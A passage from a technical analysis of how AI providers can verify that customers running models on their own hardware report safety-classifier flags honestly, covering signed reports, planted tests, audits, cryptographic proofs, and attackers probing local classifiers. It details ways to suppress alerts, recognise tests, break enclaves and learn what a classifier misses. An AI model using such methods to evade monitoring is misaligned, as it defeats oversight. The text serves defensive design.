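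The provider can't tell from a gap in the numbers what the missing report contained, and the bank can blame a network fault. The provider could therefore send a signed receipt for each report and program the enclave to stop answering after a set number of requests without one. If the limit were 100,000 requests, an attacker who blocked the reports would have about three days of use left. A lower limit would give the attacker less time, but an outage at the provider could then stop the bank's work.

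The bank's filter for outgoing alerts can't round a time or delete a field without breaking these signatures, so the enclave has to do the rounding before it signs. The filter can only check the format and pass or block the whole report, and the provider will notice if it blocks one.

### Planted test inputs

The provider can also test the whole system without trusting any of its parts. It sends the bank's model a request that the classifier should flag, then waits for the alert. If no alert arrives, at least one of the four claims is false.

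If the bank drops a fraction *s* of its alerts at random, each test has a probability of 1 − *s* of producing an alert. The probability that all *n* tests pass is

(1 − *s*)^*n*.

If each test alert has a 5% chance of going missing (*s* = 0.05), 59 tests are enough to give at least a 95% chance that one or more alerts will be missing, since the chance that all 59 arrive is 0.95^59, or about 0.0485.

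| Share of alerts dropped | Tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At two tests a day, the provider could run 59 in a month. If 5% of alerts were suppressed, it would wait ten days on average for the first missing alert.

The calculation assumes that an honest system flags every test. The bank's classifier catches only 90% of harmful requests, so about 6 of 59 new test requests would produce no alert even if the bank passed on every flag. With 5% suppression, the number would rise to about 8.6, but chance could easily hide that difference. The provider would need roughly 300 such tests for a good chance of noticing the suppression. It can avoid needing so many tests by first running each request through its own copy of the same classifier and using only those that the copy flags.

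A larger problem is that the bank may recognise the tests. Its staff can read the content, so an administrator could search the month's 1,100 or so flags for accounts that only send suspicious requests, then report every test flag and suppress the rest. Running more tests would not prevent this. To be convincing, a test has to come from an account with a history of ordinary work, and its wording has to resemble what real attackers write.

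Suppression may not be random either. If somebody deletes flags from only one account, tests from every other account will pass. Suppose that account belongs to the thief responsible for the 90 true flags. Deleting them would remove only 8% of the bank's flags, but all the true ones. To detect this, the testers would have to use that account, or one that the suppressor treats the same way.

In an on-premise deployment, the provider also has no login of its own, so it needs help from someone at the bank. This could perhaps be an internal audit department that borrows real accounts without telling the security team, as companies already do for surprise penetration tests. But this would not work if the bank's management were responsible for suppressing the flags.

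The provider could also send encrypted tests to the enclave, which would mix them into the requests going to the classifier. The bank's administrators could not pick these tests out by reading the requests. However, the tests skip the bank's own applications and network and so cannot reveal a second, unmonitored copy of the model, which is why the provider would need both kinds of test.

### On-site audits

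An auditor with permission to read the bank's content can check things that the provider cannot. The easiest is whether the reports match the log. A computer can score all million requests again, which would take one machine about 53 hours at the 0.19 seconds per prompt that Waibl and colleagues measured for Qwen3Guard. The auditor could then compare the new flags with the reports that the provider received, and an attempt to hide 90 flags would be obvious.

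The second scoring cannot reveal requests that never reached the log. To find those, the auditor needs records that the person suspected of suppression does not control, such as the logs of the applications through which staff use the model. The auditor could pick 59 requests at random from these records and look for each one in the classifier's log. By the same formula as for planted tests, this would have a 95% chance of exposing a log that omitted 5% of requests. To find a second copy of the model, the auditor would compare the number of servers and their power use with what the bank has declared.

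Audits are slow and occasional. An audit in June is weak evidence about reporting in August, and a customer that knows the date can fix problems beforehand. An auditor paid by the bank may also be too lenient, while one chosen by the provider would be the sort of outsider the bank wanted to keep away from its content.

The same doubts apply to the providers' own systems. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted before either product launched that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Customers had to rely on the companies' statements about how the software would treat their data.

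### Cryptographic proof of a verdict

A *zero-knowledge proof* could replace trust in hardware with mathematics. It convinces somebody that a calculation is correct without showing them the hidden inputs. For the classifier, it would work as follows:

1. The provider fixes the approved version by recording a hash of its weights.
2. The bank hashes each request together with some random data and sends the provider the hash. This commits the bank to the exact text without revealing it.
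3. The bank runs the classifier on the request and generates a proof that the approved weights, applied to that text, give a score of 0.87.
4. The provider checks the proof, which is much faster than generating it.

An administrator could not change the score to 0.12, because he could not produce a valid proof for it, even by breaking open the server.

The obstacle is the amount of computation the proofs require. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM system needed just under 15 minutes to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proving the bank's million requests would keep about 350 graphics cards busy all month. The figure is two years old, so proving is probably faster now, and a smaller classifier would need less computation. Even so, *Confidential LLM Inference* concluded in 2025 that enclaves were the only practical protection for running language models.

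A proof that a linear probe ran correctly would also have to cover the main model, because the probe's input comes from that model and a bank could otherwise feed the probe made-up activations. The probe does so little arithmetic that proving it alone would be easy, but proving the main model would take far more computation.

Proving only a sample would take less computation. The bank would first commit to all its requests and verdicts, and the provider would then choose 1% at random. At the 2024 speed, the 10,000 proofs would need about four cards for a month. If the bank had altered 90 verdicts, the sample would have about a 60% chance of including at least one of them.

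Even if the proofs cost nothing to produce, they would not show that the bank had committed to every request, because a request to an unmonitored model produces no hash and needs no proof. The bank would also have to hold the classifier's weights to make the proofs, and those weights could help an attacker find inputs that the classifier fails to recognise.

### What it means that the customer owns the hardware

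Research published in 2025 showed that people with physical access to a server can defeat current enclaves, and Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop such attacks. That is reasonable for a cloud, where the enclave mainly protects customers from software attacks and guards control who enters the building. In the bank's data centre, however, the bank controls physical access, and the bank is the party the provider wants to check.

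The weakness affects attestation, the release of weights and signed reports, because all of them depend on the enclave keeping its secrets. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* makes the related point that users of cloud services built on enclaves still have to trust the hardware manufacturer and others. The provider should therefore allow for the possibility that a customer has faked an attestation from its own building. Attestation still has some value, because breaking an enclave takes expertise and deliberate effort, unlike deleting a file from a queue. A bank that had broken its enclave would also find it hard to claim later that the missing reports were an accident.

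One compromise is to put the servers in a shared data centre, in a locked cage that neither the provider nor the customer can enter alone. The provider would then have to trust the company that runs the building, but a bank's staff, for example, are less likely to conspire with that company than with each other. Customers with classified sites would presumably refuse this arrangement.

Customers can also avoid flags because they control the stored logs. One of the executives Anthropic quotes about EFS is pleased that the logs "don't go anywhere else unless we want them to." The same control lets a customer delete a record before the scanner reads it, or withdraw the key so that the scan fails. A withdrawn key is easy to notice. To detect deletions, the cloud service could keep the hash of every record it writes and check at the next scan that each record is still there. The bank could also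 prevent deletions by using storage that refuses them for 30 days. It is unclear whether EFS requires either measure.

### How the safeguards hold up against each adversary

| Safeguard | Outsider with stolen credentials | Insider at the customer | The customer itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Strong | Strong, unless the insider can tamper with the hardware | Weak alone, because the customer can run an unmonitored copy |
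| Weights released only with the classifier | Strong | Strong, with the same exception | Good, until somebody breaks the enclave |
| Signed, numbered reports | Strong | Good, since deletions leave gaps | Gaps are visible, but the customer can make excuses |
| Planted tests | Good | Good, if the insider does not know about them | Weak, if the customer recognises them |
| On-site audit | Useful for finding faults, but slow | Good | Depends on the auditor and on independent records |
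| Cryptographic proof | Strong for the verdict | Strong for the verdict | Strong for the verdict, but omitted requests remain invisible |

An outsider is the easiest case. A thief with an employee's login can use the model but normally cannot tamper with the classifier or the reports, and the bank wants the alert to go out. Daily messages and a few planted tests would catch most of the accidental faults that might help the thief. If the thief gains an administrator's rights, the defences have to work against someone with an insider's access.

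The best protection against an insider is to divide responsibilities. For example, one administrator can run the model servers, another department can run the planted tests, and the provider can count the reports. An employee who wants to hide his own flags then has to fool people he may not know about. The enclave also helps by keeping the most useful files, such as the classifier and its threshold, out of his reach.

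Every safeguard depends on something a dishonest customer may control, whether the building, the log or the accounts used for the tests. Combining the safeguards makes cheating riskier and more expensive. That would probably deter a bank, which has a licence and a reputation to lose. A front company set up to misuse the model has neither, so the provider would do better to refuse it the weights.

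### On-premise deployment compared with cloud-served models

In EFS, the provider has to trust the customer much less. The cloud service records every request, and the customer doesn't run the detection software, so it can't install an old version or change a verdict. Turow told Metz that Anthropic gets its own alert, so delivery doesn't depend on the customer either. The customer could still misrepresent the flagged transcripts, because its own team reviews them.

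With Bedrock and the Google-managed version, Anthropic has to trust Amazon or Google instead of the customer, but those companies have little reason to hide one customer's flags. The physical weakness of enclaves also matters less in a cloud, because the customer doesn't have the servers in its own building. This will be true of Private Inference, for example, which will use attested confidential environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*).

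The most important difference is that a cloud provider can cut off access, and this threat helps keep the monitoring running. On Bedrock, for example, AWS blocks a request if the model requires data retention and the customer's settings don't allow it. A customer that turns off retention therefore loses access to the model immediately, and nobody has to prove why the customer turned it off.

A provider may choose not to use this power. Until 31 December 2026, AWS offers zero-retention terms to customers waiting for EFS. Under these terms, there is no stored traffic for a scanner to search.

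An on-premise model keeps running when the reports stop, unless its key expires. The provider can complain, withhold the next version or go to court, but all of this takes weeks or months. Losing updates and support would be serious for a bank that plans to use the model for years, but a customer that wanted the model for a single attack could ignore the provider's complaints.

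## Whether a local classifier helps attackers learn what it misses

Complete reporting does not help against an attacker who knows which harmful requests the classifier will miss. In the made-up month, the bank's classifier missed ten of the hundred harmful requests. An attacker who could predict these misses would send only those requests, and the bank would accurately report to the provider that it had no flags.

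In computer security, an *oracle* is anything that gives the answer to a particular question on demand. Anyone who can give the classifier an input and see the result has an oracle for whether it would flag that input. On-premise deployment puts this oracle at a customer site the provider can't enter.

### Levels of access

How much an attacker can learn depends on what he can observe. From most to least useful, the levels are:

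| What the attacker has | What he learns | How it could happen at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's weights | The result for any input, on his own computer | An administrator copies the file |
| Numerical scores | The verdict, and how far the input is from the threshold | The classifier writes scores to a log he can read |
| Yes-or-no verdicts | Only which side of the threshold the input is on | A blocking classifier refuses his request |
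| Delayed verdicts | The same, hours or days later | He reads the security team's alerts |
| No feedback | Nothing directly | He is an ordinary user and the classifier only reports |

A yes-or-no verdict gives at most one bit of information, while a score with two decimal places can give up to 6.7 bits. Requests that score 0.81 and 0.99 may get the same verdict, but someone who sees the scores can tell that the first was closer to being accepted. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that testers from the US and UK government AI institutes found weaknesses faster when they could see the scores from the company's classifiers. These testers were experts who had the developer's help, so a thief with the same scores would probably gain less.

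Delaying verdicts limits how often an attacker can learn from them. If verdicts arrive once a day, he gets about 30 rounds of feedback a month, however many requests he sends in each round.

An attacker can learn much more from a classifier that blocks than from one that only reports, because a refusal shows immediately that the message was flagged. If the bank uses one classifier and one threshold for both blocking and reporting, users can also tell which messages were reported by seeing which were refused. Separate thresholds would prevent this. If the bank blocks at 0.95 and reports at 0.80, a user who gets an answer still doesn't know whether the message was reported.

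### What the provider loses when the classifier is local

In the cloud, the provider can limit how many requests an account sends, notice repeated attempts to get past a classifier, and close the account. OpenAI says Private Safety Processing should help detect risks such as repeated probing of safeguards and coordination between accounts. The deployment standard that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 required safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question."

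Someone who copies the classifier to a spare server can be as persistent as he likes. One machine running Qwen3Guard could score 198,000 inputs, as many as attackers tried in Anthropic's test of its newer classifiers, in about ten and a half hours, with no limit on requests and no account to lose. (This overstates the attacker's advantage, since the people in Anthropic's test had to get a harmful answer from the main model as well as get past the classifier.)

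EFS doesn't give the customer a copy like this, so the case against local classifiers is mainly a case against true on-premise deployment.

### Testing the argument

The argument has six premises:

1. Someone hostile can query the classifier or copy it.
2. That person sees the verdicts.
3. Nobody notices the repeated attempts.
4. The verdicts reveal harmful requests that the classifier misses.
5. Those requests also work in real use, because the main model answers them and no other check flags them.
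6. The attacker could not have learned as much somewhere else.

If all six are true, moving the classifier to the customer's hardware makes it weaker against that attacker.

#### Who can query the classifier and see the result

The classifier scores every request to the bank's model, so every user queries it, including any AI agent that works on the bank's systems. But a report-only system doesn't show an ordinary user the verdict. The closest he gets is a call from the security team. If nobody calls, he can't tell whether the classifier missed his request, a reviewer dismissed the flag, or the team is quietly watching him. A thief with a stolen login can't tell either, unless he also gets into the security team's systems.

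An insider whose job gives him access to Safety Cases, the alerts in EFS, can learn much more. Abdullahi reports that these alerts list the IDs of flagged transcripts, so an insider who knows the IDs of his own conversations can work out which ones EFS flagged. He doesn't need to open the sealed records because he wrote the requests himself.

The customer as a whole can observe nearly everything. It can't copy weights held in an enclave, but it can still send requests and watch what comes out. Encrypting the alerts would hide the verdicts from the customer, but a bank probably wouldn't let its own data centre send messages it couldn't inspect.

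#### Whether published guard models already give the same access

Attackers can already download several guard models. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) accompanied two of them and includes a section on jailbreaks. OpenAI also offers developers a moderation service that scores text for harmful content, and OpenAI's documentation lists no abuse-monitoring retention for it.

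Research has found that inputs that fool one classifier often fool others built for the same task. Attackers can therefore practice on published classifiers even when the target is secret. These are an imperfect guide, however, because the same classifier can perform quite differently from one test to the next.

How much an attacker gains from a local copy therefore depends on which classifier the bank runs. If the bank runs a published guard model unchanged, an attacker can get the weights elsewhere, so the sixth premise is false. If it runs a published model with its own written policy, the policy is the only secret. The premise is strongest when the provider ships a classifier that nobody else can get, because an attacker could then learn things from the bank's copy that they couldn't learn from any public model.

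An attacker with a copy of the classifier file could also learn what the classifier misses at every other site running the same version. If thirty customers each have a 2% chance per year of leaking the file, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 45%. If the provider uses the same classifier in its cloud, a leak also weakens the cloud service, which is a good reason to ship customers a different one.

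#### Whether knowing the misses is enough

An attacker who knows what the classifier misses still has to get a useful answer from the main model. The model may refuse even if the classifier doesn't flag the request, and rewording a request enough to avoid a flag can make it useless to the attacker.

An attacker learns even less about a classifier that compares requests over several days. To test it, he would have to produce days of realistic traffic, and every trial would leave a record. He would also need to know how far back the comparison goes. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of the window EFS analyzes, which matters for working out what an attacker could hide by spacing out his activity. In an on-premise deployment, the bank's administrators would at least know how long they kept the logs.

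The argument that a local classifier helps attackers learn what it misses is therefore weak when the attacker is an outsider and the bank hides the classifier's verdicts and blocks access to its weights. It is much stronger for an insider who can read alerts, and strongest for a customer that is itself misusing the provider's model.

### The antivirus industry's experience

Antivirus companies have put detection software on computers they don't control since the 1980s. For much of that time, the main defence was a file of *signatures*, patterns that identify known malicious programs. A malware author could buy the product and test a program against it before releasing it.

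Online scanning services made it easier to check whether antivirus products would detect a file, but the best-known one, VirusTotal, shares the files it receives with antivirus companies. Criminals therefore paid for services that promised to share nothing. In 2018, a US court sentenced an operator of one such service, Scan4You, to 14 years in prison. Evidently, enough customers wanted private scanning to support a business, even though they could have bought the antivirus products themselves.

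Antivirus companies responded by updating the local software more often and moving part of the detection to their own servers. A modern antivirus program still recognises many threats locally, but it can also query the company's servers about an unfamiliar file. This keeps some of the detection off computers that attackers control. The company also learns about the file from the query, and can treat it as suspicious simply because no other computer has ever sent a query about it.

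The bank couldn't fully copy this arrangement, because a cloud check sends the company information about the customer's files, and sometimes the files themselves. Antivirus companies have had customers with the same objection, and Kaspersky sells a private version of its cloud database that runs inside the customer's network. The customer gets the newer information without sending its own data out, but Kaspersky can't see the queries. An AI provider also loses sight of queries when it moves its classifier to the bank.

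The comparison with antivirus software is imperfect because a malicious program usually has to run on many computers, so one victim's report can protect the rest. A request for help with a break-in needs to work only once, and the attacker can word it differently every time. Still, local antivirus software remained useful long after criminals learned to test against it. It stopped people who reused old programs or didn't bother to test, and it made the others do extra work. A classifier that some attackers have studied could help in the same way.

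### Defences and what they cost

Sealing the weights in an enclave is the most effective defense, because it removes the highest level of access and forces an attacker to use a copy that records his attempts. But the hardware is expensive, and the bank can't examine the classifier either.

The next step is to send verdicts only to the security team. In EFS, the scans that Metz describes run on stored data, so the user gets his answer before they produce a verdict. The disadvantage is that people like the penetration tester may not learn for days that their work was flagged, and so can't explain it or change their phrasing.

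Delaying the verdict also gives a thief more time to use the model. The bank can reduce this risk by alerting its security team immediately and delaying only the actions the user would notice. For example, the team could watch an account for a few hours before closing it, but would have to close it at once if the requests concerned a biological weapon.

#### Counting near-repeated inputs

Someone who is probing a classifier tends to send many similar inputs. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, designed a detector for this pattern. They worked with image classifiers in a cloud, but the idea could apply to text:

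1. The system converts each input into a short list of numbers, chosen so that similar inputs get similar numbers, and saves the list for a limited time under the user's account.
2. For each new input, it finds the most similar saved ones and calculates their average distance from it.
3. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the account.
4. The operator bans the account, either immediately or after a random number of further inputs, so that the attacker can't easily tell which one exposed him.

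Saving only the short lists takes less storage and carries less privacy risk than saving whole inputs, so the bank might be willing to keep the lists longer than the requests.

The main drawback is more false alarms. Chen and colleagues set their threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images arriving in random order. At the same rate, the bank would get about 1,000 extra false flags a month, roughly doubling its total. The real figure could be much higher, because staff who summarise contracts all day send nearly the same request again and again. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) raises the same problem with security camera stills, which look alike for innocent reasons. It also notes that attackers have found ways around one of the earlier similarity detectors.

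The same work describes another method, which counts only inputs that are hard to classify. The bank could similarly count near-repeats only when they score above, say, 0.6, which would exclude the contracts. But the warning could come late, because an attacker whose inputs are already close to the threshold may be about to succeed.

Chen and colleagues judge their detector by how many accounts an attacker uses up, assuming that each new account requires something such as a credit card or a phone number. At the bank, an insider usually has one login and a thief has to steal each new one, so a lost account is hard to replace. A dishonest customer, however, can create a thousand accounts for free. The detector also doesn't work against anyone who has the classifier's weights, because his attempts never reach it.

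#### Replacing the classifier and adding a second one

Replacing the classifier often limits how long an attacker can use what he has learned. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes regular updates to its classifiers based on how people use the models. If the bank took fourteen days to approve an update, a request known to get past the classifier would keep working for at least that long, and perhaps for months at a disconnected site. A new version trained on mostly the same examples may also miss mostly the same requests.

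An attacker learns less from a clean result on the first classifier if there is a second check, such as Anthropic's offline classifiers. In the version of Private Safety Processing where OpenAI stores the content, OpenAI may retain flagged content and also a sample of other requests for automated review. If the sample were a random 2%, there would be about an 84% chance that it included at least one of an attacker's 90 unflagged requests. This would expose him only if the second review caught something the first classifier missed.

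In an on-premise deployment, the second classifier would also be on the bank's machines, where the same insider might find it. Rerunning stored traffic through each new version of the classifier is a better option, because the insider can't practise against a version released after he sent the traffic.

Keeping the second check secret also conflicts with the bank's wish to approve any software that reads its data. The provider could tell the bank that a second check exists and which categories it covers, and give the details only to the internal audit department.

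### What to publish and what to keep secret

Cryptographers generally follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Open designs let outsiders find mistakes, and a design that relies on secrecy fails everywhere once one copy leaks. A classifier held by thirty customers could also leak, which is an argument for applying the same principle to classifiers.

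But a classifier has no key that the provider can change while leaving the rest public. Every known classifier makes mistakes that result from its weights, so publishing the weights makes the mistakes easier to find. Outsiders may report them, and the provider can then retrain the classifier, but retraining takes longer than changing a key.

Partial openness seems more sensible. Anthropic has published a detailed list of the cybersecurity harms that Claude Fable 5's classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. Attackers can learn from the list which harms the classifiers don't cover, but customers need it to understand their flags and decide what else to monitor. Anthropic also pays outside researchers who find weaknesses in its classifier systems.

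*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) discusses how much companies should show outside evaluators. A company might disclose a classifier's accuracy, and one that values outside assurance more might also disclose the classifier's weights and training data. Because precise details could help attackers, the paper suggests giving evaluators time-limited access in a controlled environment that records what they do. An independent tester could study the weights and scores of the bank's classifier under these conditions, and customers would see only the test results.

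### The people who settle false alarms

Hiding verdicts conflicts with the customer's own review of flags. A reviewer has to read the penetration tester's request, see that the classifier flagged it and decide whether the tester was allowed to send it. At the bank's rate, the reviewer will see about 13,000 flags in a year, most of them on harmless requests that looked harmful, and will learn a lot about what triggers the classifier. If the reviewer can also search the unflagged requests, he can learn what it misses.

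Tetali names appeals as a challenge for safeguards that protect privacy. Appeals are hard to combine with secrecy because a fair appeal tells the user that the classifier flagged him and, ideally, why. An insider could send borderline requests with a plausible excuse and appeal each flag to get an explanation.

The bank can limit what each person learns. It can assign flags to reviewers at random, never let anyone review his own, show a coarse severity level instead of the score, and record every search of the logs. It can tell the tester that his case is closed without telling him which sentence caused the flag. These limits will slow the reviewers down, and the tester will probably trigger the same flag again.

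None of this helps if the bank's management is the attacker, because management appoints the reviewers and can read whatever they read. The provider could withhold the full alerts from such a customer and keep only the category and severity for itself. But it usually can't tell in advance which customers are honest, so it would have to withhold alerts from honest customers too, and then nobody could resolve their false alarms.

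## Handling false alarms when the provider cannot see the content

When harmful requests are rare, most flags are false even if the classifier is accurate. Suppose the bank installs a better classifier and then has a quiet month. Its users send 1,000,000 requests, of which only 10 are harmful. The new classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. (This is realistic, since Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged about 0.05% of real traffic in their month-long trial.) It flags 9 of the harmful requests and about 500 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so

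share of flags that are correct = 9 / (9 + 500) ≈ 1.8%.

Catching the tenth harmful request would raise the share of correct flags to only about 2%. To make half of the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.0009%, one fifty-fifth of the current rate.

A flag is still informative because it raises the chance that a request is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 57. That is a good reason to look at the request, but not to punish the person who sent it.

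### What a reviewer normally adds

When OpenAI can read the content, it reviews a flag in context before acting on it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that automated systems may detect a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. The review can end in a dismissal, a more detailed human review or a finding that the user broke the rules. If the offence justifies a ban, OpenAI may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

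At the bank, a reviewer who could open the transcripts would dismiss the penetration tester's flag and others like it, reducing the month's 509 flags to about nine. The reviewer would also learn whether one person sent all the remaining requests, what that person wanted, and whether the model helped.

Without the content, the provider cannot pick out the nine among its 509 alerts. It also loses material for improving the model. Anthropic says its safeguards staff take flagged outputs to the teams that train Claude, who may then change the training or the model's standing instructions. A list of categories and severities would give those teams little to work with. The provider also has less to tell the user. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says the company may notify users of the details and reasons for an enforcement decision, but a provider that knows only "cyberattack, high"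 can give no further reasons.

A better classifier reduces the work but doesn't remove the need for a reviewer. *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, by Kumari, describes a tool that gives images a risk score so that reviewers can examine the most suspicious ones first. In OpenAI's early internal evaluations, it cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones as the existing system. A similar improvement at the bank would leave about 265 flags, of which 9 would be correct and the rest, more than 96%, would still be false.

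### Waiting for repeated flags

The provider could ignore single flags and respond only when an account collects several. An account with 10,000 harmless requests in a month expects 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5 false flags. If each error is independent of the others, the chance of exactly *k* false flags is approximately

e^(−5) × 5^*k* / *k*!.

Adding up the chances for 15 flags and more gives about 0.0002, so a harmless account would reach 15 about twice in 10,000 such months. If 100 accounts of this size produced all the bank's traffic, a threshold of 15 would wrongly single out one account about every 44 months. (Apple chose its threshold of 30 photo matches by similar reasoning.)

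Even with independent errors, this threshold would often miss misuse. Suppose a thief sends all ten harmful requests through the account of an employee who also sends 10,000 ordinary ones. On average, the classifier would flag nine of the thief's requests and five of the employee's, for a total of 14, and the account would reach 15 only about 40% of the time. The threshold also has to depend on how much an account is used, because an account with 30,000 harmless requests a month would average 15 false flags and reach the threshold in more than half of months.

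In practice, a classifier's errors are correlated. A vaccine researcher may ask every morning how a virus strain is growing, and if the classifier mistakes this for weapons work on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday. One such error every working day adds up to about 21 flags a month, so the laboratory would exceed the threshold every month without doing anything wrong. A security team has the same problem if the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of the team's requests instead of 0.05%, because 10,000 requests would then produce about 50 false flags.

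AI agents can also repeat an error many times in an afternoon, because they often resend the whole conversation to the model at each step. A paragraph that triggers the classifier once may trigger it at every later step. Suppose each error repeats in 20 requests while the average false positive rate stays at 0.05%. The account still averages 5 false flags a month, but it now has none in about 78% of months and at least 20 in the other 22%. A harmless account would therefore pass the threshold about 1,000 times as often as it would if errors were independent.

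Software can correct for some of this by grouping nearly identical requests and counting each group once. That would help with the agent but not with the vaccine laboratory, whose questions share a subject but not wording. For the laboratory, the provider could compare each month's flag count with those of earlier months, so that 21 flags would be normal and 60 would not. But then a researcher who wanted to make a weapon could trigger many flags without anyone investigating them.

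Repeated flags are useful for deciding which accounts to examine first, but settling a case usually requires a person or program with access to the content.

### Ways to settle a flag

| Method | Who decides | What leaves the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer review | The customer's staff | A verdict, perhaps with a short reason |
| Disclosure on appeal | The provider | Whatever content the customer chooses to send |
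| Outside reviewer | A third party cleared to read the content | A verdict for the provider, though the third party sees the content |
| Second model | A stronger model running where the content is | A new score or verdict |
| Agreed profile | The provider, in advance | Evidence about the customer and its work, but no transcripts |

#### The customer reviews the flag and reports back

Under EFS, the customer's security team sends its findings back to Anthropic, Abdullahi reports. Metz writes that the customer can decide how to respond to an alert, so the seven-day deadline on the Claude Platform presumably applies to the reply, not to any particular action.

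The bank needs more options than "true" and "false" when it responds to a flag. The tester's request was authorised work. An agent that went on to a thirteenth server exceeded its instructions, although nobody misused it. The bank also needs a "can't tell" option, because a reviewer without one would probably choose "harmless".

Seven days is reasonable for the tester but far too long for a stolen login, so the bank would have to close that account before finishing its report. The seven-day deadline may also conflict with the 30-day storage period. If an alert covers a pattern that began 25 days ago, the oldest transcript could expire in five days, before the answer is due. The bank should keep flagged records until it has settled the case.

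This method works well against an outsider but less well when the reviewer is judging a friend or a manager. If the bank's management is behind the misuse, the reviewer will answer every flag with "authorised work". The provider can't detect this from the number of dismissals, because an honest bank with no attackers would also dismiss every flag.

An auditor could recheck some of the verdicts. If the bank had wrongly dismissed the nine correct flags along with the 500 false ones, a random sample of 50 dismissals would have about a 61% chance of including at least one of the nine. Audits would also catch honest mistakes, which are likely when a reviewer sees more than 50 false alarms for each real one.

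#### The customer discloses content on appeal

Under Private Safety Processing, a customer may appeal, and may also share content to explain legitimate activity or to help investigate confirmed abuse, according to OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the August preview gave few details on how the system would handle false positives.

The customer's review is a regular part of EFS, whereas with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives the customer's account only if the customer volunteers it, possibly after OpenAI has already acted. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who summarised OpenAI's approach as leaving the customer with the case and the vendor with the alert. He considers the design feasible but expects verification to be difficult.

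The bank could often appeal without revealing much. It could send the tester's request with the addresses blacked out, plus a work order without names. A law firm may not be able to do this, because the request itself could be privileged. If its account is suspended, the firm has to choose between losing access to the model and asking a client for permission to disclose the request.

A customer with something to hide could send a harmless transcript in place of the flagged one. The provider could prevent this by keeping a randomised hash of each flagged transcript and checking that the disclosed version matches. The customer could still send two of three related transcripts and leave out the incriminating one. To notice, the provider would need to know how many transcripts the alert covered, and it couldn't learn that from the category and severity alone.

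The provider also has an interest in the result, since it is judging an appeal against its own classifier and perhaps its own decision to suspend the account. A different team should handle the appeal, and the contract could let the customer take it to an outside reviewer.

#### An outside reviewer reads the content

An outside reviewer could be a security firm whose staff have the necessary clearances. The reviewer would read the transcript on the bank's premises and send the provider only a verdict. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced such a service for these products.

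A firm that the bank hires will want the bank to renew its contract, and the bank may not trust a firm that the provider hires. The bank and the provider could choose a firm together and pay it the same fee whatever it decides. They could also give some cases to a second firm, without telling either firm which cases overlap, and compare the verdicts.

Outside review also brings back a problem EFS was meant to solve. Anthropic found that companies have to notify their customers and update contracts whenever they trust another vendor with data, and a reviewer who reads transcripts could well count as such a vendor. Outside review therefore suits a few serious disputes better than 509 flags a month.

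#### A stronger model scores the request again

A larger model could read each flagged transcript where the customer stores it and check whether the classifier was right. OpenAI monitors its own training runs in a similar sequence, although it can read everything in them. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes probes that detect suspicious activity, reviewer models that examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents that read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.

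The benefit depends on how often both models make the same mistake. If the larger model confirms 90% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones, about 8 correct flags and 5 false ones remain, so more than 60% are correct. But the 500 false flags are difficult cases that one classifier has already got wrong. If the larger model confirms 30% of them, about 150 false flags remain, and only 5% of the remaining flags are correct.

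Even a very capable model cannot judge the tester's request without the work order, which the bank has to supply. A dishonest customer could forge a work order or change the model's instructions so that the model treated every address as the customer's own. Attestation could reveal changed instructions but not a forged work order. An attacker could also write "this is an authorised test" in every request to try to mislead the model.

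#### The provider agrees in advance on what work is legitimate

The provider can prevent many disputes by learning about the vaccine laboratory or the security team before any flags arrive. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* does this for security work. It has three tiers of access, and each changes which requests Claude's safeguards block:

- *Defense Access* covers work such as incident response and malware analysis.
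- *Red Team Access* covers authorised penetration testing and the development of attack tools. An organisation can have up to 75 approved users.
- *Specialized Access* covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfer infrastructure. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application in collaboration with the US government.

The bank's tester would need Red Team Access, which the bank could apply for without showing Anthropic any prompts. The bank would submit proof of its security program, the names of the testing team and its leader, the team's approximate size, and evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test. It would also have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

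An administrator then assigns the access to a particular workspace, so the rest of the bank keeps the normal safeguards. Testing a client's servers requires separate approval. Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent. Anthropic warns that approved users may still encounter refusals and blocks on permitted work.

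The program mainly concerns blocking, but a provider could interpret flags in the same way. It could expect 50 cyberattack flags a month from the testers' workspace but be concerned about a single one from the mortgage department. A vaccine laboratory could have a profile that allows routine work on named viruses but not attempts to make them spread more easily.

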